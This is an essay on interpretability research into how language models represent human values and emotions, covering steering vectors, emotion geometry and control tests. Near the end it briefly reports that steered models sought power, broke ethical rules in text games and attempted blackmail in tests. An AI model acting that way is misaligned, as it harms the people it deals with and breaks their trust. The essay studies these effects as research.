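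James Russell's 1980 model arranges emotions in a circle, based on people's judgements of emotion words. One axis is valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and the other is arousal, from calm to activated. Excitement is pleasant and activated, serenity is pleasant and calm, and anger is unpleasant and activated. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) notes that psychologists increasingly favour a V shape over a circle. Strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, tend to be arousing, so neutral states sit at the bottom of the V and the two arms rise towards intense pleasure and intense displeasure.

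Both circles are statistical summaries of ratings, unlike the distance effect and the SNARC effect, which come from response times. Schwartz's circle mostly describes differences between people. It could appear in a survey even if no respondent had ever thought of benevolence as near universalism.

This makes it unclear what the circle predicts about a model. The survey measures whether people who hold one value also tend to hold another, while activations show how similarly one model represents the two values. To apply the survey result to a model, we have to assume that values people hold together are also similar in meaning, or that people write about them in similar ways. That is plausible, but it already makes word statistics a large part of the explanation. Russell's circle requires a weaker assumption because it was always about the similarity of emotion words.

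### Eighteen degrees per value

The most detailed search for Schwartz's circle is by Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*. They used a version of the theory with 20 values, which puts neighbours 18° apart, and turned it into an expected similarity for each pair:

$$T_k = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps between two values, going the shorter way round. Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart 0, and opposites −1.

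They then built a collection of about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one of the values and an answer that doesn't. For each value they computed a steering vector, meant to push a model towards answers expressing that value. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair and compared the results with the theory.

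One family of methods derives a steering vector from the activations, for instance by averaging the difference in activations between the two kinds of answer. The other searches for a vector that makes the model choose the right answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 9B, an open model from Alibaba. "Match" is the rank correlation with Schwartz's circle, before and after the model's instruction tuning, and "gain" is the increase in how often the untuned model chose answers expressing the target value.

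| Source of the vectors | Match before tuning | Match after tuning | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | |
| Differences in activations (four methods) | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.33 | 9.4 to 11.7 |
| Search for the right answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 5.5 to 9.6 |

So vectors that barely matched the circle steered this model nearly as well as vectors that matched it moderately. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the search methods find shortcuts that change the answer without capturing what the value means. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the search methods gained 6 to 7.5 points, while three of the four activation methods gained more than 17.

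The match also improved with model size. For one of the activation methods, it rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B version. But more capable models don't always match better, since the much stronger Gemma 4 31B scored 0.38.

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered a model towards one value and measured the effect on the other 19. The activation methods tended to have more positive effects on values near the target on the circle and more negative effects on values far from it. With the search methods, this pattern was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama. If the result holds up, the circle would help predict the side effects of steering.

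### Does a correlation of 0.51 mean there is a circle?

A model could score this well without arranging the values in a circle. Suppose it only divided the 20 values into two halves of the circle, one mostly about oneself and the other mostly about other people, and treated values in the same half as identical and values in different halves as opposites. The rank correlation between this arrangement and Schwartz's circle is 0.55, higher than the best result in the study. Abootorabi and colleagues' plots look rounder than two clumps, but they had aligned the plots to the theory before drawing them. A fairer test would compare the circle's fit with that of the best division into two groups.

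The statistical tests also overstate how certain the result is. The p-value for the best match is below $10^{-13}$, but this calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent when each value appears in 19 of them. The usual remedy is to shuffle the order of the values many times and count how often a shuffled circle fits as well. A match of 0.51 would probably pass this test, but with a p-value much larger than $10^{-13}$.

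A bigger worry is that the theory helped shape the data. Most of the examples came from 9,324 arguments that people had labelled with Schwartz's values. Many arguments had several labels, so they yielded about 25,500 examples, nearly three per argument. Using the same argument as an example of two values makes their vectors more alike. If labellers tended to see neighbouring values in the same arguments, the vectors would partly reproduce the labels. Abootorabi and colleagues tried favouring arguments with a single label, which made up about half of the new sample. The best method's match in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and that of raw activations from 0.22 to 0.12. They note that the change of sample could account for some of the fall. The difference between the two families of methods remained, as it did when they reworded all the examples.

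Even with perfect labels, arguments about benevolence and universalism would share a lot of vocabulary, so averaging activations over them would produce similar vectors regardless of what the model understood about values. Repeating the analysis with ordinary word embeddings, as Barenholtz did for places and dates, would test for this. If averaged word vectors matched the circle at 0.4, a richer account of the model would explain little more. *Steering Geometry* doesn't include this comparison.

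Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did test their circle against chance. They compared how a model expresses a value with an instruction such as "You value Stimulation" and without one. For each of Schwartz's ten original values, they extracted a direction for each case and then the part the two directions shared. When they plotted the ten shared directions, related values tended to cluster.

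To measure the fit, they rotated and resized the plot to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. The table shows how much of the variation the circle then explained, along with the results for random directions and for the real directions with shuffled labels.

| Model | Real directions | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
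| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

In two of the three models, the real directions barely did better than random ones. The fit was much higher, at 0.60 to 0.71, when Han and colleagues combined the values into four broad groups, but random directions also scored between 0.53 and 0.56 on that test because four points are easy to fit to a circle. The study therefore gives decent evidence for Qwen2.5 7B and almost none for the other two models.

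Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, also used a shuffled circle to test whether Schwartz's theory helps software detect values in text. They trained a small language model to label about 45,000 sentences with 19 values, and penalised it more for guesses further from the right answer on Schwartz's circle. This slightly reduced such errors, from 0.134 to 0.131 on their scale, but a circle with the values in random order reduced them further, to 0.127, so the true order gave no advantage.

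They had more success when they adjusted the trained model's final choice of labels without changing the model itself. The true circle made the labels more coherent but hardly any more accurate, while a shuffled circle and a table of which values occurred together made almost no difference. But their measure of coherence uses the true circle, so it favours an adjustment that uses it too. Without the shuffled circle as a control, the improvement during training would have looked like support for Schwartz. These results concern a small classifier and don't rule out a circle in larger models.

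### Pleasant and unpleasant, calm and excited

The evidence for emotions is stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 205,200 short stories in which characters feel an emotion without the text naming it, then averaged the model's activations for each emotion. The direction in which the emotions varied most correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the next correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal.

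Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, using new stories that Claude wrote to the same design. This version of Gemma was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The correlations with human ratings were 0.72 and 0.67 on the two axes, so a model doesn't need assistant training to arrange emotions this way. Hollowell also shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times, and none of the shuffled versions matched the human ratings as well on either axis.

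Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it was a main axis only in later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. When the analysis included only the 45 emotions with human ratings, the axis moved. Using Claude's stories for both models makes the comparison fairer, but some of the agreement between them could come from the way Claude writes about emotions.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this possibility. In the study, two smaller open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each wrote a set of stories and then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer, so it somewhat overstates how well the models match those ratings.

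| Model reading the stories | Stories by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Apertus 8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

For arousal, the results depended much more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may contain more cues to how activated a character is. For valence, all four combinations of writer and reader gave similar peaks, although the two models reached them at different depths.

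The prediction is also easier to meet for valence than for arousal. As Hollowell recounts, researchers had recovered human ratings of emotion from simple word embeddings years earlier, and in 2016 Hollis and Westbury found valence, but not arousal, among the main components of such embeddings. Gemma's token embeddings already correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, but with arousal ratings at only 0.18. So word statistics probably account for a good part of the pleasant–unpleasant axis, while arousal depends more on how the model processes the whole text.

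The body-and-culture view could explain why arousal is harder to find, since arousal partly describes the state of someone's body. A simpler explanation is that a word such as "surprise" usually doesn't show how activated a person is without context, and a fixed embedding has none. The fairly strong arousal axis in Claude and Gemma 2 suggests that enough context can supply much of this missing information.

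### A circle, a V or a filled disc

The emotions could match human ratings of both valence and arousal without forming a circle. They could fill the space between the two axes or lie along a V.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, argue that language models arrange emotions in a circle. They extracted vectors for 27 emotions from Reddit comments that people had labelled, and asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the emotion words. They then found the combination of principal components that best reproduced the model's ratings. On the resulting axes, the emotion vectors lay roughly in a ring.

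Sun and colleagues chose the axes to fit the ratings, so a ring in the plot may just reflect a ring in the ratings. They reply that the ratings were of single words and the vectors came from whole comments, so the method didn't guarantee a match. That is true, but in Llama 3.1 8B the fitted axes reproduced the ratings with correlations of 0.97 and 0.87, so the plot could not have looked very different from the ratings. Their check on 44,728 other words is more independent. In that check, the valence axis correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71, but the arousal axis reached only 0.23.

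The ring is not very distinct. Sun and colleagues measured this by dividing the points' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, so a thinner ring scores higher. The three models scored 4.1, 3.1 and 2.8. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so there is some evidence of a ring in Llama and none in Qwen3 14B.

Choi and Weber found that emotions formed something closer to a V in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a simple classifier could tell apart the activations for comments expressing them. Neutral comments lay near the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. This map matched human ratings better than shuffled labels did in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. However, they used only the comments that the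 model had labelled correctly, fewer than one in five for either model. This selection could make the emotions look more neatly separated than they are.

Human ratings can produce either shape, depending partly on which emotions researchers include. Ratings of a list with many calm, pleasant states and tired, unpleasant ones will form a rounder shape than ratings of a list of common feelings. Researchers who want to predict the shape in a model should therefore settle on the list and collect human ratings for it first. It is much safer to predict that pleasant and unpleasant emotions will separate, but the same prediction follows from word embeddings.

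### Which side is good?

People link good and bad with sides of space, although neither circle has a left or a right. In 2009 Daniel Casasanto reported that right-handers tend to associate good things with the right and left-handers with the left. He proposed that people come to link "good" with the side on which they act more fluently.

Word statistics have trouble explaining this bodily mapping. "Right" has the same double meaning for every English speaker, so if people learned to link good with right from language, left-handers should put good things on the right, as right-handers do.

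A text-only model has no stronger hand, so it has no evident basis for linking "good" with either side. It might still match most people by linking "good" with "right", either because "right" also means "correct" or because most writers are right-handed. It could also give a left-hander's answer if told to play one, since descriptions of Casasanto's experiments are probably in its training data. Neither result would mean that the model had acquired the mapping the way people do.

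### Knowing about values and having them

If someone found a perfect Schwartz circle in a model, with every control in place, it would show that the model represents how values relate to one another. It would not show that the model applies value words as people do, or that those values guide its behavior.

The circle can't show which values a model holds, because it doesn't rank them. A person who lives for power and a person who lives for other people's welfare both fit the same circle, and differ only in which part of it matters to them. Each could also describe the other's values accurately, just as a con artist may understand honesty very well without valuing it.

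Applying value words correctly is a separate skill from knowing how values relate. Yeste and Rosso gave Qwen2.5 72B, now an old model, the definitions of 19 values and asked it which ones a sentence expressed. It scored 0.243 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their much smaller trained classifier scored 0.293. Describing the order of the circle to Qwen made its labels slightly more consistent with the circle, but its score fell to 0.240. The scores are low partly because the value a sentence expresses is often debatable. Emotion words seem easier to apply, because the valence axis hardly changed when Sun and colleagues replaced their models' ratings of emotion words with human ones.

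To find out what a model prioritises, researchers have to make it choose. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the Q-sort, a psychological method in which people sort statements into a fixed number of columns so they can't rate everything as important. They had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns and found three typical viewpoints. Twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, ranked the same statements ten times at each of two randomness settings.

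Zheng and colleagues compared the distances between statements in the human results with those in each model's results, and the highest rank correlation was only 0.176. But the method may have made a close match unlikely, because the human distances came from differences between viewpoints, while the models' distances came from variation between repeated runs of one model. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so there was no variation to analyse.

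Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem with a simpler comparison, correlating each model's average ranking with whichever of the three human viewpoints it matched best. Half of these correlations were below about 0.14, and the highest was 0.33. GPT-5.1's ranking also changed drastically when they reworded the instructions. At the less random setting, its rankings under different wordings had a correlation of only about 0.10, although they ran each wording just three times. If a model's priorities depend this much on phrasing, a single ranking is weak evidence of what it values.

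Even a stable ranking would only show which values a model states, and models, like people, may not always act on the values they state. There is some evidence that representations of values and emotions can affect what models do. When Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B towards power, it sought power and broke ethical rules more often in text-based games. Steering it towards benevolence had the opposite effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering along emotion vectors could make Claude more likely to attempt blackmail in tests.

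These experiments show that altering a representation can change a model's behaviour, but not that the same representation governs behaviour without intervention. The effects also don't depend on the circle, since the search methods in *Steering Geometry* changed the models' answers by moving along directions almost unrelated to it. In Qwen3.5, instruction tuning, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour, weakened the circle, so it would be a mistake to treat a clearer circle as a sign of better values.

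A better test of whether benevolence guides a model would place the model in many differently worded situations where helping someone conflicts with another goal, such as finishing an assigned task. If the model usually helped, researchers could remove its representation of benevolence and see whether it stopped helping. They would also need to test removing other directions of the same size, because random damage can also change a model's choices.
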